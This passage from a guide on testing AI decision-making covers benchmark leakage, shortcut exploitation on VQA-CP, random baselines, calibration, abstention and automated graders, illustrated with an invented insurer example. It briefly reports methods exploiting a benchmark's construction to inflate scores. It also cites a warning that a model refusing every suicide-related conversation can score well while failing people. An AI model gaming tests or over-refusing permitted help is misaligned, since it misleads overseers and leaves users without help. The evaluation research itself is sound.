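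The strongest models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in the esoteric languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, even though the models received the language's documentation. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in these languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, reused the problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. This time they tested six agents that could edit files, run their programs without limit and submit up to three answers. The next table gives the scores from both studies and the number of projects tagged with each language on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Python has 684,596.

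| Language | GitHub projects | Best score, March 2026 | Agents' scores, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 5.0–98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 31.3–100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 5.0–100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5–100% |

GPT-5.4 took part in both studies at the same reasoning setting, and its score rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100% without any additional training data. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language by writing a Python program that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this in Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems instead of 79, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Weaker agents gained much less from the same tools. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% across the four languages, compared with 99.7% for GPT-5.4.

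A measured rate on unfamiliar tasks can therefore depend heavily on the model's tools, so testers should provide the ones it will have in use. These results would also have been hard to predict from a familiar test. According to their vendors, the same six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from popular Python projects.

The esoteric languages do not separate rarity from difficulty well. Sharma and Chopra say the languages are hard by design, and that this matters more than their rarity. The March scores fit that view, since models did better in Befunge-98 than in Whitespace and Brainfuck, which both have more projects on GitHub. ReDial, the dialect benchmark, separates rarity from difficulty better.

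### Leakage and its signs

*Leakage* occurs when test items, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall the answer, so its score no longer shows how well it would do on new cases. Leakage is common because developers train on web text and researchers publish their tests online.

One sign that a model has learned a public test's items is a higher score on that test than on new items of the same type and difficulty. Sharma and Chopra cite a comparison of GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, with GSM1k, a similar set kept free of leakage. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Another sign is a sudden drop in accuracy on items that date from after the model's training cut-off. A third is that the model can continue an item word for word from its opening lines.

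Another easy check is to change the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test. In one study that Sharma and Chopra cite, this lowered accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by up to 13%. Such a drop is weaker evidence of leakage, because the order will also affect a model that is simply biased toward the first option.

None of these checks can prove that a model has not seen the test cases. Searching an open training corpus for them helps, but an exact search misses reworded copies, as do the phrase counts used to estimate coverage. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on esoteric languages. That was probably true before they published their benchmark, but the benchmark now gives developers a reason to train for it, and its test cases are public.

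The insurer's simplest protection is to keep its cases private, but it should still check whether the model's provider may train on claims submitted during the test.

### How a test of unfamiliar cases becomes familiar

A test can lose its value even if none of its items leak, because developers may learn how its cases differ from the training data. This happened to VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. It is an existing data set rearranged so that, for each of 65 question types, the answers common in training are rare in the test. If most training questions that begin with "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". A model that guessed from the question without using the image would therefore do badly.

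Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most methods published for VQA-CP exploited this construction, deliberately or not. To show how much this could raise scores, they wrote a program that ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the number questions right, while the best published methods in their comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. On familiar questions held out from the training data, the program got only 55.4% and 11.1% right.

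Researchers had missed the problem for two reasons. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test questions. They also retrained the model on a more balanced data set before checking its performance on familiar questions, and the trick did little harm there. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, and using several kinds of difference between training and test data.

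Base-novel pairs can become familiar in the same way. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on terminal tasks, and in a second version replaced half of the tasks with altered ones from AGNI. Success on new altered tasks from Endless Terminals rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, while success on the base tasks hardly changed. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, success rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. The model may have become more adaptable, or it may have learned the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make, and further tests with AGNI can't easily show which.

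The insurer's 40 altered car claims have the same weakness as VQA-CP, because the usual decision is wrong in every one. An employee who noticed this could raise the score by telling the model to do the opposite of what it normally would. The insurer should add claims in which a clause changes but the right decision doesn't. It should also tune the model on different cases and reserve some altered claims for a later test.

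### Sampling the use case

A set of unfamiliar cases can easily become a set of hard ones, because experts remember the awkward claims and testers are tempted to drop any item that every model gets right. Choosing items because a particular model failed on them is worse, since it guarantees that model a low score regardless of how often it decides well across the whole use case.

The tester should instead define the population first, such as all claims expected under the new rule next year, and draw cases from it at random. If the test includes extra cases of rare kinds, the weighting described in the first section corrects for them. With W the real share of each kind and r the model's rate on it,

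good-decision rate = Σ W × r,

where the sum runs over all the kinds. Suppose that 90% of claims under the new rule have complete paperwork and 10% are disputed. The insurer tests 30 of each, and the model gets 18 and 9 right. The plain average is 27 out of 60, or 45%. The weighted rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%.

Altered tasks need a similar correction. Every novel task in AGNI contains a change that defeats the original solution, whereas most real tasks presumably don't. If such changes affect a share p of real tasks, the overall rate is

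(1 − p) × base score + p × novel score.

For GPT-5.5 on Endless Terminals and a p of 5%, this gives 95.9%, assuming the real changes are like AGNI's. To cover a range of cases, Singh and colleagues sorted the pairs by difficulty, by the size of the fall and by how plausible the change would be in practice, then sampled across the combinations. The resulting sample does not reproduce how often each change occurs in real work. One of the two models they used to estimate difficulty, GPT-5.4-mini, was also among the seven they tested, so the selection may have affected its score.

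When nobody has insured a kind of asset before, there are no past claims from which to calculate the shares. The insurer could estimate the shares from the policies it has sold and from claims on the most similar assets, write the estimates down before the test, and replace them as real claims arrive.

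## Deciding what counts as a good decision

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that pays €20 for heads and costs €10 for tails. Accepting is a good decision for anyone who can afford to lose €10, because the bet gains €5 on average. If the coin lands tails, the outcome is bad, but accepting was still the right choice given what anyone could know before the toss.

The difference between a good decision and a good outcome matters when an insurer marks its test cases. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) describes a system that sends each claim to either ordinary handling or specialised review. A claim that looks routine may become expensive for reasons nobody could have anticipated, and a mishandled claim may still settle without trouble. If the insurer marks each decision by its outcome, the score mixes the quality of the decision with luck. Luck largely evens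 out over thousands of claims, but a use case with thin training data may offer only forty. Outcomes can also take months or years to arrive, and the insurer sees them only for the decisions it took.

Testers therefore need a standard for the decision itself. Four are common, and they differ in how much the tester has to know. A checked answer key requires the right answer to every case, and expected value requires the probability and value of each possible result. Agreement with experts requires only people who can judge the case. Consistency requires the least, since the tester needs only the decider's own stated beliefs and preferences.

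### Checked answer keys

An answer key suits cases with one right answer that people can verify, such as whether a policy had expired on the day of an accident. But Florian Brand, a research engineer who builds tests for AI models, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that the experts who write difficult questions are sometimes slightly wrong. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that decides every case correctly scores 95%.

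DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory, shows how a second expert can reduce this problem. Its questions concern situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of itself, choose. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oesterheld wrote most of the 407 scored questions and Cooper independently validated all of them. The team expects a model that answers every question correctly to score at or very near 100%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 98%. Random guessing scores 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

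Another 130 DTBench questions have no objectively correct answer, so they don't count towards the score. One of their topics is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational. If DTBench scored these questions, a model's score would depend partly on whether its answers matched the theory that the question writer favoured.

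### Expected value and regret

Many decisions have no answer that is certain to turn out best, but the tester knows the odds. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For an option a and possible states of the world s,

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability of a state and v(a, s) is the value of choosing a in that state. *Regret* is the value of the best available decision minus the value of the decision taken, so for a decision d,

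regret = max EV(a) − EV(d),

where the maximum runs over all the available options.

Accepting the coin bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5, and declining has a value of 0. Declining therefore has a regret of 5, and accepting has a regret of 0, even if the coin lands tails. If a tester calculated regret from the result of the toss instead, a person who accepted and lost would be given a regret of 10 for failing to predict a fair coin.

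An insurer could use the same calculation for a claim with a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose paying a fraudulent claim loses €2,000, and an investigation costs €200 and always exposes the fraud. Paying at once then has an expected loss of €600, so its regret is €400. If the claim turns out to be honest, paying will look like a good decision, but its regret is still €400.

Regret also measures how bad a decision was, whereas the good-decision rate counts any option worse than the best one as an error, whether it is worse by €1 or €10,000. The probabilities are hard to find, however. They are known in games and artificial tests, but a kind of asset that no one has insured before has no past claims from which to calculate them.

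### Comparing beliefs and choices in a changed world

When the probabilities are known, a tester can also tell whether a poor decision came from a poor estimate or from using a good estimate badly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using text puzzles in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working.

In one puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally, the key opens the chest on 80% of attempts and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same in both worlds, so one failure could be bad luck. If a share c of chests has changed, the ideal belief that this chest is one of them after k failures is

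belief = c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2^k).

When 5% of chests have changed, the ideal belief rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one attempt left, the hammer's probability of winning equals this belief, and the key's is 0.8 × (1 − belief). The hammer is better once the belief exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice before switching.

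Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The scripted player in these games switched tools with a probability equal to its belief. They then applied reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that led to a win. At each decision they measured the model's weight on the hammer, meaning the hammer's share of the probability that the model gave to the two tools. They calculated two distances:

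distance from ideal belief = |weight − belief|,

distance from best choice = |weight − b|,

where b is 1 if switching is better and 0 if it isn't. The table shows the average weights for chests of which 5% had changed, with distances calculated from those averages.

| | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal belief | 21% | 57% |
| Best weight on the hammer | 0% | 100% |
| Models' weight, before → after RL | 22% → 10% | 56% → 77% |
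| Distance from ideal belief, in points | 1 → 11 | 1 → 20 |
| Distance from best choice, in points | 22 → 10 | 44 → 23 |

Before RL, the models' weights matched the ideal belief almost exactly, but their choices were poor. After two failures, they still chose the key 44% of the time, although the hammer was more likely to work. RL improved the choices and moved the weights away from the ideal belief. It rewarded winning, and a player wins most often by always choosing the better tool, even when it is only slightly better.

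If the model's belief is far from the ideal belief and its choices fall on the wrong side of the threshold, this suggests that it started from a wrong assumption or misread the evidence. It probably needs better information or more relevant examples. If its belief is close to the ideal but its choices are far from the best one, the fault is probably in how it turns its estimate into an action. A developer could fix that without retraining by having ordinary software calculate the expected values and pick the best option. This works only if the model's numbers are still good estimates. After RL, the weight of 77% is weak evidence of how likely the chest was to have changed.

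A single weight can't match both the ideal belief and the best choice unless that belief is 0 or 1. To score both, a tester should ask the model separately for a probability and a decision.

The experiment also varied how often the training games showed the switch. When they showed it in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, RL closed 83% of the gap in reward between the original models and an ideal player. When they showed it in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 training runs learned to switch, and RL made the models even less likely to try the hammer. With four to eight times as much RL, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when the rate was one in 232. These models had at most 85 million parameters and played in an artificial world, so the thresholds don't carry over to commercial models.

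### Agreement with experts

For most claims the insurer has neither a verifiable key nor known probabilities, so it compares the model's decisions with those of its claims experts. Helzner (2026), in *Measuring AI Decision Quality*, argues that a score against labels measures conformity to whatever produced the labels. The score measures agreement with the experts if they produced the labels, and may measure agreement with the company's habits if the labels come from old files. If the insurer's experts still apply last month's practice to claims under the new rule, a model that applies the new rule correctly will lose points for doing so.

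The insurer can reduce this risk by writing down what the experts should consider, such as the policy wording, the evidence in the file and the consequences of a wrong refusal. Otherwise, two experts may disagree because they have different aims, and the tester won't know which aim the score reflects.

Experts also disagree when they share an aim. Suppose six of ten experts would refuse a claim and four would pay it. Under a majority vote, refusing counts as right and paying as wrong, although four qualified people chose to pay. The tester could instead score each decision by the share of experts who agree with it, so that refusing scores 0.6 and paying scores 0.4. Claims on a new kind of asset will probably divide the experts more than car claims do, because the experts have little experience of them either.

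The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* covers research on how many raters a test needs. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated ratings of toxic language, chatbot safety and offensive content, modeled on five real data sets. They found that the usual three to five raters per item were often too few, and that reliable results that capture the range of opinion generally need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the tester divided them well. Covering many items with a few raters each worked best for measuring agreement with a majority vote, while measuring the range of opinion required more raters on fewer items. The insurer would need 400 ratings to get ten opinions on each of its 40 claims for the new asset.

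Disagreement also limits the score a model can reach. LMCA, a companion to DTBench, tests how well models judge arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The final answers in these fields are often contested, but experts can still rate individual arguments. LMCA contains 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', and identical ratings would score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score only about 85, because the expert ratings contain noise. A model that scores 80 is therefore only about 5 points below the limit.

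### Consistency with stated beliefs and preferences

A tester can check, without knowing the right answer, whether a model's statements and choices are consistent. For example, the probability that a claim is both late and fraudulent can't exceed the probability that it is late. ACCoRD, another companion to DTBench, contains nearly 14,000 machine-generated constraints of this kind on probabilities and preferences. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 of them and use only those in their overall index. Separate copies of the model answer the related questions, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

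The tester has to name a rule connecting beliefs to choices before calling a choice inconsistent with the decider's beliefs. Helzner uses *subjective expected utility*, which replaces the known probabilities in the expected-value formula with the decider's own probabilities, and the values with the decider's preferences. Other rules give different answers. For example, someone who wants to minimise the worst possible loss would decline the coin bet, because accepting could cost €10 and declining costs nothing.

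These checks are useful where data are thin because they need no past cases. The insurer could raise the chance that the receipt is forged in a claim for the new asset, leaving everything else the same. The model should then be more inclined to investigate, as it should if a fraudulent payment would cost more. If its choices don't change, or change in the wrong direction, something is wrong, even if nobody knows the best decision on the original claim.

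Passing the checks proves much less, because, as Helzner points out, a system can follow its standard consistently and still be wrong about the probabilities or the values. For example, a model that treats all beekeepers as fraudsters and refuses all their claims is consistent, but it is wrong about the probability of fraud.

### Recording tendencies where nobody agrees on the answer

In some fields, even experts with the same information and the same aim may not agree on a standard. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, deals with this by recording what models recommend without marking it right or wrong. Its 400 scenarios are divided equally among escalating a dispute, intervening abroad, cooperating with other states and forming alliances, and each offers two or three responses. The testers repeated the scenarios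 with different countries in the roles, which produced 66,473 observations.

In the escalation scenarios with two responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and a Llama model about 45%, though both models are now old. The choice of model matters, but these rates don't show which model decides better, because a state may invite an attack by never escalating or start a war by escalating readily.

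Both models were more likely to recommend escalation to France and the United Kingdom than to the other countries in the example. This might be a bias, or it might reflect real differences between countries, such as their military strength. A tester could call it an error only after stating which differences should affect the recommendation. The insurer should likewise record its model's tendencies on claims that its experts can't settle, but leave those claims out of the good-decision rate and report how many it left out, since they are likely to be concentrated in the kinds of claim with thin data.

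### When no option is right

Sometimes none of the options on the list is acceptable. For example, a claim for the new kind of asset may belong with a department that isn't on the model's list. The right decision is then *abstention*, which means declining to choose or passing the case to a person.

A decision model's output can fail to show that every option is unsuitable, because many models divide a total probability of 100% among the listed options. Four equally unsuitable options then get 25% each, just as four equally suitable ones would. An unsuitable option that is slightly better than the rest may get most of the probability. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) built a decision model with a permanent extra answer, "no option fits", and removed the right option from 30% of its training lists. Most of the benefit came from these training examples, and less came from the mathematical form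 of the extra answer.

Marín tested ZeroPoint and other systems on 900 requests and support tickets, half of which had no suitable option. A decision counted as correct if the system chose the right option when there was one, or abstained when there was none. He gave systems that could not abstain an extra option, "None of these". He also counted *silent mistakes*, cases with no suitable option in which the system chose an option anyway with a probability of at least 90%.

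| System | Correct decisions, of all 900 cases | Silent mistakes, of 450 cases with no suitable option |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPoint | 53.6% | 7.8% |
| Clef-flash | 53.3% | 5.8% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | 26.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol decided correctly almost equally often, but GPT-6.1 Sol made far more silent mistakes. For these two models, the probability is the confidence stated in their answers. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss most of the silent mistakes.

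The share of correct decisions is hard to interpret by itself, because half the test cases have no suitable option and a system that always abstained would get 50%. Marín's figures imply that ZeroPoint was right in about 39% of cases with a suitable option and 68% of those without one, and that Clef-flash was right in about 56% and 51%. Their totals are nearly equal only because the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of case. If 5% of real cases had no suitable option, ZeroPoint would make about 40% correct decisions and Clef-flash about 55%.

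*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test of abstention in mathematics. It includes 99 problems that mathematicians submitted for the benchmark and reviewers rejected because they contained contradictions, lacked necessary assumptions or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it diagnoses the flaw, so declining to answer is not enough. No tested model's average score over three attempts per problem reached 50%. GLM-5 came closest with 49.5%, while GPT-5 scored 43.1% and Qwen3-235B 2.7%. GLM-5 found the flaw in at least one of three attempts on 73.7% of the problems, so it found many flaws in some attempts but missed them in others.

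Skill at solving problems predicted these results poorly. On the 340 sound problems in the main part of the benchmark, GLM-5 scored 9.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.4% on the flawed ones. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on sound problems but did not improve recognition of flawed ones as much. Most of the tested models date from 2025.

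Tests that reward every abstention have the opposite fault. As Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a model which refuses every conversation about suicide could do well on a test of refusals while failing people who need help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The insurer similarly needs to know how often its model chooses an option when it should abstain and how often it abstains when an option fits. These errors have different consequences, which will matter when the insurer sets a threshold for referring claims to staff.

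### Calibration and the Brier score

A model that states probabilities can be wrong about its own reliability. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states a probability of 80%.

Testers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar stated probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference, weighted by the size of the groups:

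expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average stated probability|,

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Marín reduced ZeroPoint's error from 3.7% to 1.7% by readjusting two numbers in the finished model on 982 held-out lists. He measured this on lists that he had also used to decide when to stop training, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the model is on unfamiliar cases.

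A model can look well calibrated overall but be badly calibrated where its training data are thin. Suppose the insurer's model assigns each decision an 85% probability of being right. It is right on 85.3% of all claims, so its calibration seems nearly perfect. But it is right on 92% of car claims and only 15% of claims for the new asset. The insurer should check calibration separately for each kind of claim.

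Calibration also doesn't reward a model for telling cases apart. If 70% of claims are valid, a model that gives every claim a 70% chance of being valid is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing among them. The *Brier score* covers both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what was true,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

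Take two claims, of which the first is valid and the second is not. One model gives both a 90% chance of being valid, so its Brier score is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41.

Another model gives both a 60% chance and scores (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26. If the insurer pays every claim that the model rates more likely valid than not, the two models lead to the same decisions and are right equally often. The first has a worse Brier score because it was more confident when it was wrong. Both score worse than a model that gave 50% each time, which would get 0.25.

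The calibrated model that assigns a probability of 70% to every claim has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A second model might separate the same claims into a large group, of which 90% are valid, and a small group, of which 10% are valid, and assign those probabilities. It would be just as well calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.09.

A model can't improve its expected Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If the true chance is q, the expected score for stating p is q × (p − 1)² + (1 − q) × p², which is lowest when p = q. This makes the Brier score useful alongside the good-decision rate, which stays the same whether the model was 51% or 99% sure of its choice.

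### Checking automated graders

Multiple-choice decisions are easy to mark. Free-text answers, such as an explanation of why a claim needs an investigation, need a grader, and testers often use another language model. In *Soohak*, GPT-5-Mini only had to judge whether each model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. A grader that has to judge whether a decision was sensible has a harder task, and it can make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both learned from similar data.

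Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Anthropic wants developers to prioritise defining what they want to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. Its separate guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, says the definition must include what counts as a pass or a fail. Human experts and an automated grader can be compared only if they follow the same definition.

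High overall agreement with people is not enough, because an automated grader can still pass many of the bad decisions. Suppose the insurer's experts and a grader both mark 200 decisions, of which the experts consider 170 good and 30 bad. The grader passes 168 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 186 decisions, or 93%, but passes 40% of the bad ones.

That error rate has little effect on the measured rate for car claims, where few decisions are bad. On the new kind of asset, the model got 6 of 40 claims right. If the grader makes errors at the same rates there, it will pass about 6 of the right decisions and 14 of the 34 wrong ones, so the measured rate will be about 49% instead of 15%. The insurer should therefore have people mark a sample from every kind of claim, with extra cases from the kinds with thin data, and report the grader's two error rates separately.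 With only 40 claims, having experts mark them all would be simpler.

### Adding the cost of errors

So far, the insurer has counted every wrong decision equally, but a wrong decision on the new kind of asset costs it much more than one on a car. The insurer therefore sets the cost of an average car error at 1 and measures other costs in that unit. If the experts' decision costs nothing extra, the loss on each claim is the regret of the model's decision.

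| Kind of claim (invented data) | Cases | Wrong decisions | Cost per error | Loss | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 700 | 56 | 1 | 56 | 0.08 |
| Household | 200 | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Under a rule one month old | 60 | 27 | 5 | 135 | 2.25 |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 40 | 34 | 20 | 680 | 17.00 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 147 | | 901 | 0.90 |

The new kind of asset accounts for 4% of the cases and about 75% of the loss. Correcting every car error would raise the average good-decision rate from 85.3% to 90.9% and reduce the loss by 56. Correcting three errors on the new asset would raise the average by only 0.3 percentage points but reduce the loss by 60.

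Using one cost for each kind of claim is a simplification, because refusing a valid claim and paying a false one rarely cost the same. The insurer could record the two errors separately if it had enough cases. The cost of 20 is also a guess, as the insurer has never handled claims for the new asset before. If the cost were 5, the total loss would be 391, and the new asset would cause 170 of it. The new asset would remain the largest source of loss as long as each error on it cost at least four times as much as a car error.

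## Comparing the model with random choice

The insurer's model decided 55% of claims under the new rule correctly, but 15% of claims on the new kind of asset. Claims under the new rule have two options, so random choice would get about 50% right. Claims on the new asset have five options, so random choice would get about 20% right. Although the model's two scores are far apart, it did about as well as random choice on both kinds of claim.

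The *random baseline* is the expected score of a chooser that ignores the situation and picks an option at random. Unless the tester states otherwise, the choice is *uniform*, meaning every option is equally likely. A raw score is hard to interpret without this baseline, since 55% is only slightly better than random choice with two options but far better with a thousand.

### The uniform baseline

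If a case has k options and one is right, an option picked uniformly at random is right with probability 1/k. This holds however the right answers are distributed. Even if "pay" is right in 90% of claims, a coin toss is right, on average, in half of those claims and half of the rest.

When the number of options, k, varies between cases, the baseline is the average of 1/k over the cases. If half the cases have two options and half have ten, the baseline is (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 30%. Using the average number of options, which is six, would give 17% and make the model look better than it is.

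When a case has several right options, the random-choice baseline depends on what the chooser has to do. The table shows this baseline for m right options out of k.

| What counts as a good decision | Random baseline | With k = 5 and m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking any one of the right options | m/k | 40% |
| Naming the complete set, knowing how many are right | 1 / (number of ways to pick m from k) | 10% |
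| Naming the complete set, with a coin toss for each option | 1/2^k | 3.1% |

For a model that states probabilities, the comparison is with a chooser that gives every option 1/k. One common score is *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and a confident error costs a lot. The uniform chooser's log loss is

−ln(1/k) = ln k,

or 0.69 for two options, 1.39 for four and 1.61 for five.

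The Brier score also extends to several options, by adding up the squared errors on all of them. The uniform chooser is off by 1 − 1/k on the right option and by 1/k on each of the others, so it scores

(1 − 1/k)² + (k − 1) × (1/k)² = 1 − 1/k.

With two options, the score for a 50% forecast is 0.5 when it covers both options and 0.25 when it covers only one statement. Testers need to check which version a published figure uses before they compare it with a baseline.

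### The chance-adjusted score

Suppose a model knows the right answer in a share a of the cases and picks uniformly in the rest. With a random baseline b, its expected score is

s = a + (1 − a) × b.

Solving for a gives (s − b) / (1 − b). The general form, which also works for scores where lower is better, is

chance-adjusted score = (score − random baseline) / (perfect score − random baseline).

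A chance-adjusted score of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to random choice, and a negative score is worse than that. For car claims, the score is (0.92 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.89.

| Kind of claim (invented data) | Cases | Right decisions | Expected by chance | Good-decision rate | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 700 | 644 | 175 | 92% | 0.89 |
| Household | 200 | 170 | 50 | 85% | 0.80 |
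| Under a rule one month old | 60 | 33 | 30 | 55% | 0.10 |
| On a kind of asset never insured before | 40 | 6 | 8 | 15% | −0.06 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 853 | 263 | 85.3% | 0.80 |

On the two kinds of claim with thin training data, the model made 39 right decisions out of 100, and random choice would be expected to make 38. The score for all claims is still 0.80, so adjusting the average for chance does not reveal the problem. The insurer has to adjust the score for each kind of claim separately.

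It is safer to read the chance-adjusted score as a position between chance and perfection, because it does not always equal the share of cases in which the model can identify the right answer. A model that can rule out two of four options, but picks at random between the other two, is right half the time. Its score is 0.33, although it can never identify the right answer without guessing.

A perfect score may also be unattainable, as when the experts disagree. The tester could then replace the perfect score in the formula with an estimate of the best attainable score, and should report the change.

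### Tasks with several steps

When a task takes several decisions, the baseline depends on how many routes lead to success. If each of five steps has four options and only one sequence works, a random agent succeeds on average once in 4^5 = 1,024 attempts. If the agent can instead repeat a step until it works, a one-in-six chance per try gives it an 84% chance of success within ten tries. Testers rarely know all the routes, so they have to run a random agent many times and count its successes.

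In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for AutumnBench, a test of how well agents learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment. It has 43 small grid worlds, each with its own rules. An agent first explores a world without being given a goal, then takes a test in it. In the planning test, the agent must make part of the grid match a given pattern.

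At each step, the random agent picked one of six types of action: a click, a move in one of four directions, or a wait. For a click, it chose a cell at random. Warrier and colleagues ran it about 50 times in each world and stopped each run after 1,000 steps. Its mean success rate over the 43 planning tasks was 0.399. It solved nine tasks every time and never solved 13 others.

An average baseline of 39.9% therefore describes few of the individual tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model each solved nine planning tasks, a score of 20.9%. Solving the nine tasks that the random agent always solves would be no evidence of skill, but solving nine of the 13 that it never solves would be strong evidence. The tester has to compute a baseline for each task and compare the model with it.

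All five models in the main experiment scored below the random agent's average on planning, ranging from 14.0% to 34.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Warrier and colleagues added later, scored 55.8%, or 0.26 after adjusting for chance. The comparison may be unfair to the models because they made one attempt at each task and could give up at any time, while the random agent could keep acting at random for 1,000 steps. A fair comparison would give the random agent the same number of steps as the model.

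The random agent also has to meet the same standard as the model. In another AutumnBench test, a rule changes partway through and the agent has to report when. Warrier and colleagues found that random actions triggered the change with a mean probability of 0.80. Triggering the change is much easier than noticing it and naming the right moment, so 0.80 can't serve as the baseline for detecting it.

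A random agent can pick uniformly among types of action or among individual actions. Most of the worlds have about 16 × 16 cells. In a world of that size, an agent that picks among the six types of action clicks one time in six, while one that picks among all 261 individual actions (256 clicks and five others) clicks 98% of the time. Their success rates could be very different, so a published baseline should specify how the agent picks.

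### Better choices, worse probabilities

Baselines vary just as much among single decisions. Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) built MMDM (Massive Multitask Decision Making), a benchmark of 5,448 questions for decision models. The questions fall into 16 categories and have between 2 and 1,024 options. Choosing uniformly at random gets 25.35% of the single-choice questions right overall, but between 4.1% and 46.3% depending on the category.

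The next table shows six categories for one of the 28 models tested, Microsoft Decision-1. The chance-adjusted scores are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Uniform choice | Microsoft Decision-1 | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence validation | 46.3% | 76.2% | 0.56 |
| Policies and exceptions | 35.6% | 59.0% | 0.36 |
| Emotion recognition | 9.2% | 47.8% | 0.43 |
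| Workflow decisions | 4.4% | 43.5% | 0.41 |
| Option logic | 25.7% | 38.2% | 0.17 |
| Constraint planning | 4.1% | 13.5% | 0.10 |

By raw score, the model seems better at applying policies and exceptions than at recognising emotions. After the adjustment, the order reverses because the policy questions are much easier to guess.

Over all single-choice questions, Microsoft Decision-1 was right 61.36% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25.35%. But its stated probabilities were worse than a uniform guess on the 703 separate MMDM questions whose right answer is a set of probabilities. For example, if the described conditions imply that a request to a service succeeds 70% of the time, the right answer is 70% for success and 30% for failure. The *Soft Brier* score is the Brier score for several options, with these correct probabilities in place of 1 and 0. Microsoft Decision-1 averaged 0.2795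 and the uniform guess 0.2051, which makes the model's chance-adjusted score −0.36.

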